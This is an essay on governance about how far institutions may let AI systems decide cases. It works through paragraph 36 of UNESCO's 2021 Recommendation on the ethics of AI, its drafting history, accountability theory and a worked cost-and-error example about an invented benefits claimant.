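# Ceding Decisions to AI Systems: Where Human Responsibility Must Remain, and How Non-Binding Principles State the Limit

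## What ceding a decision means, and what responsibility and accountability are

To cede a decision to an AI system is to let the system's output determine what happens, without a person deciding the individual case. Institutions do this because a machine is often faster, cheaper or more accurate than their staff. The main international texts on AI ethics allow it, but hold that human beings remain responsible for whatever the system decides. The fullest statement of that condition is paragraph 36 of UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, which the organization's member states adopted in November 2021. The paragraph relies on distinctions that people blur in ordinary speech, above all the one between responsibility and accountability.

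### One payment, four arrangements

An invented case makes the distinctions clearer. A benefits agency pays housing support to 200,000 households. Every month, a model built by an outside supplier from past cases compares each household's file with wage records and produces a score, the estimated probability that the household no longer qualifies. The agency treats any score above 0.9 as grounds for stopping the payment. One recipient, Marta, earns little and still qualifies. But her employer has filed the same month's wages twice, so her income looks double what it is, and her file scores 0.94. What happens next depends on how the agency has organised the work.

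1. Advice. The score appears on a caseworker's screen beside Marta's payslips and letters. The caseworker goes through the file and decides.
2. Approval. The software drafts a stop notice, which waits in a queue until a caseworker approves or rejects it.
3. Intervention. The stop takes effect overnight. A supervisor has a list of the night's stops and can reverse any of them, or suspend the whole run.
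4. No review. The stop takes effect and nobody at the agency looks. Marta finds out when her rent payment fails.

If the staff do nothing, Marta keeps her money under advice and approval but loses it under intervention and no review. By the definition above, the last two cede the decision, because the output takes effect unless somebody undoes it, and no person has decided Marta's case. The distinction is less clear in practice. A caseworker with 300 notices in the queue may approve every one unread, and to Marta, approval then looks exactly like no review.

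The four arrangements are not UNESCO's own categories, though some of its provisions favour one over another. In health care, member states should ensure that humans always take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI systems assisting (paragraph 123). That allows AI systems to advise, and perhaps to act with human approval, but rules out the arrangements further down the list. After a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, people should be able to learn the reasons and make their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it (paragraph 38). An agency could comply with paragraph 38 under any of the four arrangements, as long as it had staff with those powers.

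### What an agency can hand over

Each arrangement on the list cedes more than the one before it. Under the advice arrangement, the agency already hands over the task of estimating whether Marta qualifies. Under intervention, the model also gains control, meaning the power to start or halt what happens to her payment, although the supervisor can still halt the system. Authority to decide is separate from control. It is the standing of an output as the agency's own decision, and software has it only if somebody confers it, for example through an internal order under which a stop triggered by the model counts as a stop by the agency. An agency could also hand over control and keep authority. For instance, payments might freeze automatically for ten days, with a caseworker's signature required to turn the freeze into a stop.

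In paragraph 36, UNESCO's member states accepted that people may resort to AI systems "in decision-making and acting", which seems broad enough to cover all of this. Marta's story contains a decision about her payment and an earlier decision, probably made in a meeting she never heard of, to let the model settle payments of this sort. People picked the 0.9 threshold and signed the order. Under paragraph 36, that earlier decision stays with humans, who may cede control only "in limited contexts".

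They also kept back responsibility and accountability, though it is not obvious that these should stay with humans when everything else is handed over. A director who delegates Marta's case to a junior clerk passes on some responsibility, because the clerk can answer for a careless decision, while the director still answers for choosing and supervising the clerk. When the director delegates to a model, the question is whether there is anyone to take on that responsibility. The position in paragraph 36 is that there is no one to do so.

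### Senses of "responsible"

People use the word in at least four senses, and all of them are likely to come up once Marta complains.

Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought the outcome about. The duplicate wage record, the score and the overnight payment run are all causes of her missing money. Causal responsibility does not require a mind (a burst pipe is causally responsible for a ruined carpet), so an AI system can be causally responsible for a great deal without contradicting paragraph 36.

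Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, and it exists before anything goes wrong. The agency's head of payments has a duty to ensure that eligible people get their money. The supplier has a contractual duty to test the model.

Moral responsibility is what makes blame or credit deserved. Most accounts require that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen and could have acted differently. If the supplier's test report included a warning that duplicate records lead to wrongful stops, and the head of payments signed it without reading it, she is open to blame. If nobody had ever seen a duplicate filing before, perhaps no one is to blame.

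Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns to a person or an organisation. One form is liability, a duty to compensate or bear a penalty, which can exist without moral fault. The agency may owe Marta two months' arrears even if all its staff behaved well.

"The model did it" can therefore be true in the causal sense without settling who is responsible in the other three senses. Some philosophers also argue that an AI system can cause harm for which it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible, a situation known as a responsibility gap.

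The provisions around paragraph 36 concern moral and legal responsibility. In paragraph 35 of the Recommendation, UNESCO asks states to ensure that "ethical and legal responsibility" can always be attributed, at every stage of a system's life cycle, to a physical person or an existing legal entity. Under paragraph 42, responsibility and liability for decisions "based in any way on an AI system" should ultimately be attributable to AI actors, according to their role. An AI actor is any person or organisation involved in at least one stage of the life cycle, from research and design through financing and use to dismantling. The supplier, the head of payments and the agency all qualify. Because responsibility can be attributed to a legal entity, the "human" responsibility of paragraph 36 may lie with an agency or a company rather than a particular human being.

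### Accountability as a relation

Accountability, unlike responsibility, requires two parties. The definition that best fits this subject comes from the Utrecht public administration scholar Mark Bovens, whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge the conduct, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote with European Union institutions in mind, but the definition applies to a benefits office with little change.

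Suppose Marta goes to the ombudsman, who then serves as the forum in Bovens's scheme. Account-giving has three stages. First, the agency informs the ombudsman by handing over the test report, the reasoning behind the threshold and the log for Marta's file. In the second stage, debate, the ombudsman asks why the threshold was 0.9 and why nobody screened for duplicate records. Finally, the ombudsman judges the agency's conduct, and consequences may follow. Bovens says "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries secure redress without any formal power to sanction, and because a forum may also approve or reward. The consequences may never come, or another body may bring them about, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then presses the minister. But Bovens insists that they must be possible, and without that possibility the agency is only supplying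 information.

Several familiar practices fail this test. If the agency publishes the model's error rate on its website, that transparency helps a forum but doesn't make anyone answer its questions. If the minister orders the agency to switch the model off, that is control, which Bovens treats as the wider category because orders and budgets can direct conduct without anyone having to justify it. A log file, or an automatically generated paragraph of reasons in Marta's letter, covers at most part of the informing stage, and someone still has to answer questions and face the consequences.

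There is usually more than one forum. Bovens counts at least five kinds: political (parliaments, voters, the press), legal (courts), administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional (disciplinary bodies of peers) and social (interest groups and clients). They apply different criteria, so an agency may satisfy an auditor on cost and then lose in court on lawfulness. Forums also face what Bovens, like others before him, calls the problem of many hands, because an outsider can rarely tell who contributed what. A forum can respond by holding the organisation to account as a single body, by making its head answer for everyone, by picking any member to answer for the whole, or by judging each individual on his or her own contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach the most morally adequate because it follows contribution rather than formal position. Ceding a decision makes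 that approach harder. Under the advice arrangement, the ombudsman can ask a caseworker what she made of Marta's payslips, but under no review there is no such caseworker, and the ombudsman has to question the people who chose, tested and installed the system.

*Two Concepts of Accountability*, a separate article by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for praising or criticising how officials behave, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can call an actor to account. Paragraph 36 uses the word without specifying which kind is meant or naming a forum. The mechanisms are elsewhere in the document, chiefly in paragraph 43, where UNESCO calls for oversight, impact assessment, audit, due diligence, protection for whistle-blowers, and systems whose workings people can trace. The designated staff member in paragraph 38 is also close to a forum,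 since that person has the power to amend a decision, which is one of the consequences Bovens lists.

Translation makes the distinction between responsibility and accountability even less clear. Bovens observed in 2007 that French, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Dutch and Japanese had no exact equivalent of "accountability" and did not yet separate it from "responsibility". French or Spanish readers of paragraph 36 may therefore see less difference between the two ideas than English readers do.

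### What a UNESCO recommendation is

Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, can adopt conventions by a two-thirds majority and recommendations by a simple majority. A convention is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it (formally consent to be bound). States cannot ratify a recommendation. According to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper for the experts who prepared the first draft, the General Conference uses recommendations to set out principles and norms and to invite states to apply them, in the hope of influencing national law and practice. International texts that state norms without creating legally binding obligations are usually called soft law.

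The AI text followed that pattern. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that experts representing 102 member states took part in the negotiating sessions of April and June 2021. According to UNESCO, the 193 member states adopted the resulting text by acclamation that November. Its opening resolution recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis".

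The UNESCO Constitution requires each state to put a recommendation before its competent authorities within a year of the session that adopted it, and to report on what it has done about it. These reports are generally due every four years, according to the UNESCO working paper. A government that reads paragraph 36, disagrees and does nothing has broken no obligation created by the Recommendation, but one that never submits the text to its authorities has neglected a duty of membership. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes UNESCO's recommendations on education as non-binding, but adds that states are politically and morally obliged to implement them. That is a fair description of what governments take on when they publicly adopt such a text, but paragraph 36 on its own gives Marta no grounds to sue. UNESCO does address the text to her government, both as a lawmaker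 and as an AI actor, and the agency that stopped her payment is part of the state.

### The wording of paragraph 36

The paragraph's central clause is that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Most of the document's provisions use "should", but this one uses "can never", which is odd for a recommendation because it reads like a statement of impossibility. Taken literally, no agency could violate it. Whatever the director writes in her order, responsibility for Marta's payment will not have moved. But she can behave as if it had, and leave Marta with nobody to complain to. The word "ultimate" also matters, because it allows any amount of machine activity as long as responsibility ends with people.

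The other parts of the rule surround this clause, some of them in neighbouring paragraphs of UNESCO's text:

- a permission: people may choose to rely on AI systems "for reasons of efficacy", in limited contexts;
- a refusal to let the AI system take over responsibility, which is the core clause itself;
- a demand, in paragraph 35, that it always be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity;
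- human oversight, also in paragraph 35, by individuals and, where appropriate, by the public;
- an exception for life-and-death decisions, which "as a rule" people should not cede.

Paragraph 26 widens the exception by also requiring "final human determination", meaning that a person makes the last decision, where a decision's effects are irreversible or difficult to reverse. The agency can refund a stopped housing payment in an afternoon, so the stopped payment alone seems not to meet this condition. It is much less clear whether Marta's case meets it if she has lost her flat by the time the refund arrives.

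## How UNESCO's member states worded the limit, draft by draft

The words about effects that are difficult to reverse, on which Marta's claim to a human decision might depend, first appeared when governments negotiated the text in the spring of 2021. Independent experts had written two drafts in 2020 without them. Some of the other changes between drafts were only stylistic, but others determine who has to do what and help explain the odd statement that an AI system "can never" replace human responsibility.

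### Experts first, then governments

UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 experts from all the organization's regions in March 2020. They worked online because of the pandemic and after six weeks produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May. Public consultation over the summer drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text and finished UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) on 7 September.

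UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), by Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, describes the next stage, in which governments negotiated the text. Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments, which UNESCO's secretariat worked into the draft in January and February 2021. Government experts met for a week in April but only reached paragraph 25, just before the first paragraph relevant here. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, therefore led three weeks of informal consultations on the rest. Delegations submitted over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. They discussed every amendment, in a little over 40 hours of meetings in total, and withdrew many that found no support. The formal session in June then approved most paragraphs one by one.

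The table shows what happened to the four paragraphs that contain the rule, numbered as in the final text. Paragraphs 35, 36 and 42 were numbered 27, 28 and 41 in May 2020. June and November 2021 share a column because the General Conference adopted the June wording of all four with only trivial corrections.

| Provision | May 2020 | September 2020 | June and November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, reliance | "would have to share control with AI systems" | "would have to rely on AI systems" | "would choose to rely on AI systems" |
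| 36, responsibility | AI systems should assist, "but never to replace ultimate human responsibility" | "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability" | unchanged |
| 36, life and death | nothing | nothing | "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems" |
| 26, final human determination | nothing | for "scenarios that involve life and death decisions" | also for an impact that is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" |
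| 35, attribution | "should always be possible" | "must always be possible" | "Member States should ensure that it is always possible" |
| 42, liability | "attributable to AI actors" | unchanged | "attributable to AI actors corresponding to their role" |

Geingos names the states behind many of the disputes, but she doesn't say who was behind any of the changes in these four paragraphs. Their timing is easier to establish. The experts wrote "can never replace" before governments sent in their written comments, although the phrase sounds like diplomats' wording.

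*UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (GPD) on 30 April, quotes the sentence in paragraph 26 from the draft then under negotiation, and it still had the September wording. So the widening of that paragraph came out of the talks among governments in May and June. The other changes of 2021, including "choose to rely" and the new last sentence of paragraph 36, could have come from those talks or from the secretariat's revision in the winter.

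### From "have to" to "choose to"

In May 2020 the experts wrote that people sometimes "would have to share control" with AI systems for reasons of efficacy. Their sentence had two faults. First, it went on to mention a decision to *cede* control, which is more than sharing it. A caseworker who reads Marta's file with the score beside it shares the work with the model, but she has no part in an overnight stop. Second, the experts described relying on AI as a necessity and then as a human decision, although people who have to do something have little left to decide.

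In September, the experts fixed the first fault by replacing "share control" with "rely". "Have to" remained until 2021, when "choose to" replaced it and made the sentence consistent.

An agency that has to rely on a model, because no staff could check 200,000 files a month, can present the arrangement as something that happened to it. The new verb, "choose", also removes that excuse by making reliance a decision, and others can ask the agency for its reasons. Paragraph 26 changed in the same direction. In both 2020 drafts, only the choice of an AI *method* needed a justification, but in UNESCO's final text the choice to use an AI system at all needs one too.

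"Humans would choose" is still imprecise when applied to an office. The director who signed the order chose to use the software, but a caseworker who came to work and found it already installed hardly did.

Before they started writing, the experts had the secretariat's working paper, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), which included a long table of principles from existing documents. One entry came from COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, which in 2019 had called for human control of AI "at all times", a much stricter demand than anything in paragraph 36. According to a note beside the entry, human control could be detrimental in some situations. The secretariat also pointed out elsewhere in the paper that constant control may be impossible, and that human control therefore depends on being able to attribute the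 consequences to someone.

Other entries were about keeping responsibility rather than control. A World Economic Forum tool from 2020 included the principle that responsibility for an AI's decisions "should never be delegated to the AI". The Montreal Declaration of 2018 states that AI systems must not lessen human responsibility when decisions have to be made. The experts took this second approach, allowing people to give up control within limits but requiring them to keep responsibility.

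The middle clause of paragraph 36, which leaves the decision to cede control with humans, also resembles the "decide-to-delegate" idea in AI4People, an ethical framework that Luciano Floridi and colleagues published in 2018. In both, a machine may make a decision only after people have decided to let it. The resemblance doesn't prove that the experts borrowed the idea, which is general enough for them to have arrived at it themselves. AI4People is also not among the documents excerpted in the secretariat's table of principles.

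### What "can never replace" means

In May 2020 the core of the rule was a duty on those who research, design, develop, deploy and use AI systems. They should do so to *assist* humans in deciding and acting, and never to replace humans' ultimate responsibility. A supplier that sold the benefits agency a product on the promise that nobody would have to answer for its decisions would have acted against this duty.

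The September revision replaced the duty with two statements, that humans "can resort to AI systems in decision-making and acting" and that an AI system can never replace their responsibility. The claim about responsibility became more absolute, because it no longer has a "should". The rule also became more permissive. Software that stops payments without human review does not obviously assist anyone in deciding, so the May text was at least in tension with that arrangement. The September text removes that tension, provided that people chose the arrangement and remain responsible for it.

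The experts also added "and accountability" in September. The secretariat had warned them in April that ethics texts often confuse responsibility with accountability. It listed four meanings of "responsibility" alone, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and advised them to make clear whether a principle attributes an act to someone or makes someone bear the consequences. Paragraph 36 uses both terms without defining them.

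As a statement of fact, "can never replace" is doubtful. If the agency closes its complaints office and no court will hear the case, nobody answers Marta's questions and nobody is held accountable, whatever UNESCO's members adopted. The law could also change to give AI systems legal personality. The same states recommended against this (over a comment from Japan that the discussion should stay open), and they would have had no reason to do so if it could not happen.

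If the clause is read as a definition, it is true but uninformative, and it would not change how a director runs her agency. Any responsibility that a machine might come to hold would not be *human* responsibility, so in that sense it could not replace human responsibility.

The drafting history gives some support to reading the September sentence as a command, since the clause was one in May 2020 and no published reason for the rewrite suggests that the experts wanted to drop the command. But the September sentence isn't addressed to anyone, as a command normally is, and it is hard to name the act it forbids.

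A fourth reading seems to fit best. Lawyers often use "cannot" to mean that an act will not have its intended effect. In many countries, a shop cannot exclude its liability for injuring customers through carelessness. The owner can put up a sign saying so, but a court will ignore it. Paragraph 36 works the same way if it means that ceding a decision never relieves the people who ceded it of responsibility. This would explain why the experts wrote "can never" instead of "should never".

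The comparison is weak, though, because a court can disregard the shop's sign, but a voluntary recommendation gives no court the power to reject "the system decided" as an excuse. Where national law gives Marta no way to reach a responsible person, that excuse may work very well. The clause therefore depends on governments to make it true, which is the subject of paragraph 35.

### Who has to make attribution possible

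The final version of paragraph 35 gives member states the job of making it possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system. They can write liability laws and require public bodies to keep records. The experts' September 2020 draft didn't say whose job this was, although its verb was stronger. The experts had changed "should always be possible" to "must always be possible", and the final version went back to "should". If Marta's government has done nothing, an opposition politician can now ask why and cite a provision addressed to that government.

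The states made two smaller additions. Attribution should also be possible "in cases of remedy", meaning when someone seeks redress, and public oversight should be "inclusive". The phrase "existing legal entity" has been in the text since May 2020. The word "existing" prevents governments from satisfying the paragraph by creating a legal person for the AI system.

Paragraph 35's loss of "must" looks less serious beside other edits to the principles. Paragraph 47, on open standards and on measures for adapting to new technology, went from "must" to "should" in the same period. In paragraph 46, the experts had written that international law and sovereignty "should be respected", but the final text uses "must". In the final principles, "must" appears mostly where the text refers to obligations that states already have, such as those under human rights law, while "should" is the normal verb for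 what the Recommendation adds. On that pattern, paragraph 35 changed from a demand that sounded like existing law to a new request to governments.

During the talks on the Recommendation, Russia proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the clause that recommends the text to member states. Several delegations thought this was already understood, but they accepted the words. According to UNESCO's rapporteur, when delegations reached the next clause, on the role of business, a consensus formed against weakening it too much, because the text was now explicitly non-binding. Russia and Iran also wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. Most states replied that a non-binding text would leave national law intact anyway.

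So the lack of legal force made it easier to keep firm wording, and it may have helped keep "can never" in the text too. Geingos records no objection to that phrase, although delegations argued for hours over some other paragraphs.

### Liability according to role

The change to paragraph 42 is short but affects many people. Both 2020 drafts made responsibility and liability for decisions based on an AI system ultimately attributable to "AI actors", without distinguishing among them. This was tolerable in May, because the experts defined AI actors as those who play an *active* role in the system's life cycle. In September they widened the definition to anyone involved in at least one stage, including end-users. The liability clause then covered a caseworker using the software on her first day in the same terms as the company that built the model.

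The words "corresponding to their role" make the supplier responsible for how it tested the model, the head of payments for the threshold, and the caseworker for what she did with the notices in her queue. The member states also added themselves to the paragraph's first sentence, so that they and AI actors assume their "respective" ethical and legal responsibility.

Dividing responsibility by role is fairer than holding everyone responsible for everything, but it gives each party a reason to blame another. The supplier can argue that it delivered a score and that the agency chose 0.9. The agency can reply that it relied on the supplier's tests, and both may be telling the truth. Paragraph 42 requires that responsibility "always ultimately" reach some AI actor, but it has no method for dividing responsibility when roles overlap, and no rule requiring one party to compensate Marta and then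 recover the money from the others.

### Global Partners Digital's objection

Paragraph 26 began as a test of proportionality. In September 2020 the experts added its first reference to life and death, along with the requirement of "final human determination". Under the May draft, the chosen AI method should not have an "excessive" negative effect on the Recommendation's values. The experts also tightened this in September by deleting "excessive", and the states later added that use of the method must not violate or abuse human rights.

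GPD still found the sentence on human determination much too narrow. It argued that a person should make the final decision, or at least be available to make it, whenever an AI system's decision has a serious impact on someone's human rights. Its example was sentencing a convicted offender. For less serious decisions, where a human decision may not always be feasible, it wanted human rights oversight and accountability instead.

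The final text partly meets GPD's request. It covers decisions "understood to have an impact that is irreversible or difficult to reverse", and scenarios that *may* involve life and death decisions, where the earlier draft had those that do. Sentencing probably falls within it, since nobody can give back a year in prison. But GPD had asked for a test of how seriously a decision affects a person's rights, and the states adopted a test of whether somebody can undo the effect. The two tests often give the same answer. They differ in the first weeks of Marta's case, when losing her housing money may seriously affect her rights and the agency can still repair the loss with a bank transfer. GPD's test could require a human decision there, and paragraph 26 as written probably does not.

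The states' test can also be too broad. Read literally, it applies to trivial irreversible decisions, such as permanently deleting a spam message. The sentence sets no threshold for how much the effect has to matter, though a sensible reader will assume one. It also doesn't specify who has to "understand" that an effect is irreversible, or when.

Paragraph 38 partly addresses GPD's concern for less serious decisions. It includes a right to put one's case to a staff member who can review and correct a decision, which appears in neither of the 2020 drafts of the transparency principle. Review after a decision is a weaker safeguard than having a human make it, but a stronger one than publishing an error rate.

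GPD's criticism may have led a delegation to propose the wider paragraph 26, or a delegation may have noticed the same weakness independently. The criticism appeared on the last day of the April session, and the new wording was in place by the end of June. But states had already proposed amendments during that session, and the rapporteur does not mention GPD. GPD also complained more broadly that the draft relied on undefined ethical language where human rights law would have been clearer, and the result there was mixed. According to Geingos, delegations insisted that human rights law was the most important source, but the adopted text still contains two of the phrases that GPD wanted removed, "quality of life" and "just" societies.

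### Where paragraphs 26 and 36 diverge

With the addition to paragraph 36, the Recommendation has two provisions on life and death, under different principles. Their requirements overlap but are not the same.

The plainest difference is in scope, since paragraph 26 covers irreversible decisions of any kind and the last sentence of paragraph 36 covers only life and death decisions. That sentence also opens with "as a rule", which leaves room for exceptions, and paragraph 26 has no equivalent. Suppose an AI system controls an implanted defibrillator and decides when to give a shock, with no time for a cardiologist to confirm it. A government could defend the device as an exception under paragraph 36, but on a literal reading of paragraph 26, a person should make the final decision. The note in the secretariat's table that human control could be detrimental describes cases like this one, but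 no version of paragraph 26 allows for them.

The two provisions also use different concepts. Paragraph 36 is about who decides the individual case, whereas an institution might try to supply the "final human determination" of paragraph 26 later in the process. For example, an immigration service might have a model refuse asylum claims and an officer reconsider every refusal that the applicant appeals. Applicants who appealed would get a final human determination, but the model's output would be final for those who missed the deadline, so the service would have ceded the decision in their cases. The service could claim that a human determination was always available, but the states wrote that human determination "should apply", which fits a person deciding every such case better than a right to ask for a human decision. "Available" was GPD's word, proposed as an alternative to "required".

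UNESCO's text contains no rule about which paragraph prevails. Paragraph 11 provides only for a "contextual assessment" when principles conflict, one that takes account of proportionality and complies with human rights. To respect both paragraphs, a government could apply the limit to the decisions covered by paragraph 26 and allow the exceptions in paragraph 36 only where waiting for a person would put lives at risk. This would allow the defibrillator but not the asylum model, because an officer has time to read the asylum file.

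## When relying on an AI system for efficiency is justified

Most decisions a public office makes are neither matters of life and death nor hard to undo. For these, paragraph 36 lets people rely on AI systems "for reasons of efficacy" and leaves them to judge when the reasons are good enough. Efficacy means getting the right result. In practice, people often rely on AI systems for efficiency, which means getting a result at lower cost, and an agency can have one without the other.

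### The case for ceding

The most obvious advantage is speed. A post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would review the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a result, which a human referee would sign or revise. Claimants would benefit as well as the department, because a referee who spends three hours on each case finishes only two or three a day while other claimants wait for money.

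Accuracy matters more. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) concludes that machine-learning tools will often make fewer mistakes than officials in decisions that governments make in large numbers. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases by Richard Berk, Susan Sorenson and Geoffrey Barnes (2016). It estimated that using a model's forecasts to decide which defendants to release before trial could cut the share of those released who offended again from 20% to 10%. Huq notes that other researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by a particular person. These tools predict a single outcome, so their record is weak evidence about software that reads a whole file and drafts a ruling, as Nevada's would.

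A model also treats identical files identically, which caseworkers don't always do. Huq's example is sentencing in American federal courts, where judges once had to follow guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. But consistency is only worth having if the rule is right, because a model that misreads duplicate wage records will misread them for everybody.

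An agency may even have a duty to cede decisions to a model if the model makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers. By keeping the caseworkers, the agency would knowingly accept more wrong decisions, and the affected households could fairly ask why they got the less reliable decision-maker. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes from Huq the conclusion that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Insisting on humans can lead to worse decisions. Huq recounts that in 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. The people who took over the task found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

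Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that the deep flaws of humans don't show that machines would be an improvement, because that comparison ignores the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Their argument has more force for judging whether a tenant had a good excuse for missing an appointment than for checking whether a household's income is above a limit, which is a matter of arithmetic.

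### Ten thousand cases

Even where the question is arithmetical, a lower error rate isn't enough to justify relying on an AI system, because it also matters what happens after a mistake. Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 cases to decide (all figures are invented). Caseworkers cost 40 euros a case and get 6% wrong, but appeals correct 80% of their errors. An AI system costs 1 euro a case and gets 4% wrong, but appeals correct 30% of its errors. The caseworkers would leave 120 wrong decisions uncorrected, and the system would leave 280.

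| | Caseworkers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | €400,000 | €10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 600 | 400 |
| Corrected on appeal | 480 | 120 |
| Never corrected | 120 | 280 |

The system makes a third fewer mistakes and leaves more than twice as many in place. It saves 390,000 euros and adds 160 lasting errors, so ceding is cheaper only if a lasting error costs less than about 2,440 euros on average. The general formula for this break-even cost is

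(c₁ − c₂) / [e₂(1 − r₂) − e₁(1 − r₁)]

where c is the cost of a case, e the error rate and r the share of errors that appeals correct, with 1 for the caseworkers and 2 for the system. Here that is 39 / 0.016, or 2,437.50 euros. The number of cases cancels out, so a larger agency has no better argument for ceding than a small one with the same rates. If Marta receives 600 euros a month, the break-even cost is about four months of her support. Should a typical wrongful stop last a year, the agency would do better to keep its caseworkers.

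Correction rates can differ this much for ordinary reasons. A caseworker who has read Marta's file can tell her which document is missing. An overnight run may produce a letter without reasons, and many people don't appeal a decision they don't understand.

The agency could also spend some of its savings on reducing the system's lasting errors. To match the caseworkers' 120, the system would need an error rate of about 1.7% if appeals stayed as they are, or appeals would have to correct 70% of its errors if the error rate stayed the same. Alternatively, if the system proposed stopping 1,000 of the 10,000 payments, caseworkers could check each proposal before the payment stopped. At 40 euros per check, this would cost 40,000 euros, about a tenth of what the agency saves. Caseworkers would then still decide which payments to stop, and the agency would cede only the decisions to continue paying.

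The sum leaves out several considerations, some of which favour the system. Errors that an appeal corrects still hurt people in the meantime, and there are 480 of those under the caseworkers against 120 under the system. Other omissions favour the caseworkers. An average hides the difference between an overpayment of 50 euros and an eviction, and the sum offsets the losses of 160 households with the agency's savings, as if the same people gained and lost. Machine errors also tend to come in batches. One faulty update at a payroll company could double the recorded wages of thousands of people overnight, though such a fault is easier to repair once someone notices it.

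The 4% figure is also uncertain, because an agency rarely knows its true error rate. If it counts successful appeals instead, it will find 480 mistakes by caseworkers and 120 by the system. It will conclude that the system makes a quarter as many mistakes as caseworkers, when the true figure is two thirds, and the system will look even better if its decisions become harder to appeal.

### Conditions for handing over a decision

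In the AI4People framework of 2018, Floridi and colleagues argue that human autonomy requires people to keep the power to decide which decisions to take. They may give up particular decisions when a strong reason, such as efficacy, outweighs the loss of control, but it must remain possible to override the delegation. A pilot who switches on the autopilot still commands the aircraft because she chose to use it and can switch it off. She would lose that command if she could not switch it off, however well the autopilot flew.

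The argument doesn't establish who holds this power. The benefits agency chose the model and can withdraw it, but Marta can do neither. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, point out that delegating technical judgement doesn't determine who should set the goals or answer for the consequences. The model may estimate probabilities extremely well, but the 0.9 threshold reflects how many wrongful stops the agency will accept to save money. Somebody has to make that choice knowingly for the delegation to count as a human one.

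The delegation also needs a boundary. Huq, who otherwise supports machine decisions, would limit them to questions with enough historical data and a measurable outcome to predict, and exclude decisions with an ethical component. He was writing about predictive tools, but software that drafts whole rulings, as in Nevada, can produce an answer to almost any question. Technical limits therefore mark the boundary less clearly, and an agency has to write it into its own rules. The agency might let the model check income but never judge whether a tenant has made "reasonable efforts" to find work. Such a boundary is harder to enforce with AI agents, which take many steps without approval of each one.

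To be able to revoke the delegation, an institution must keep people who can make the decisions without the AI system. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes how an institution can lose the ability to do without its software. Each successful delegation removes a chance to practise the judgement involved, and the institution may redesign its work on the assumption that it will rarely need that judgement. The loss becomes apparent only when someone has to explain or repair a decision. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can still turn the model off, but then it has nobody to decide the 10,000 cases.

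Finding errors requires a method that doesn't depend on complaints. Huq mentions inspecting a tool's source code and testing how it behaves in use. The agency could also have caseworkers decide a random sample of 500 cases a month from scratch. If the true error rate is 4%, they should find about 20 mistakes a month, whether or not anyone had appealed. Undoing an error means restoring what the person lost, which for Marta includes the arrears and the bank's charge for the failed rent payment.

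Finally, the people affected need a way to contest the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process (the American guarantee of fair procedure), alongside regulation of whole systems. Yao adds that a formal right to complain is not enough if people can't find out what data and assumptions a decision was based on, or what remedy they can ask for. Paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation partly meets these needs by providing for a designated member of staff who can correct a decision.

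### Objections that better accuracy does not answer

These conditions mostly deal with the risk of error. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had a different worry in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The book is associated with a distinction between deciding, a calculation that a program can do once it has a goal and a rule, and choosing, which takes judgement that draws on values and experience a computer doesn't have. Weizenbaum accepted that a computer might sometimes reach correct verdicts as a judge, but he thought it should not have the job because it would reach them on a basis that no human being should accept.

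A defender of the benefits agency can accept all this and reply that people made the choice when they wrote the rule, and that the model only applies it. This reply works for a household whose circumstances those people had in mind, but less well for one they never considered, because somebody still has to choose whether the rule should apply there.

Yao reaches a similar position by imagining a system that carries out every task perfectly once people have specified it, but has no authority to decide which purposes should govern. People would still have to set its goals, give reasons for relying on its output and hear challenges, and they would have to be able to refuse or redesign the whole arrangement. In one of Yao's examples, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody she can reach can explain why the rule is as it is. Part of the conclusion follows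 from the assumption, since a system without authority over purposes leaves them to somebody else, but ceding works the same way in the benefits agency.

Reasons matter to Marta because they let her see where the mistake is and show that the agency owes her a justification. Software can now write reasons, but this only partly helps. In the Nevada plan, the tool supplies an analysis and the referee signs the decision if he or she agrees. A referee might agree with the result without following the analysis, and the claimant would then receive an argument that no person had relied on.

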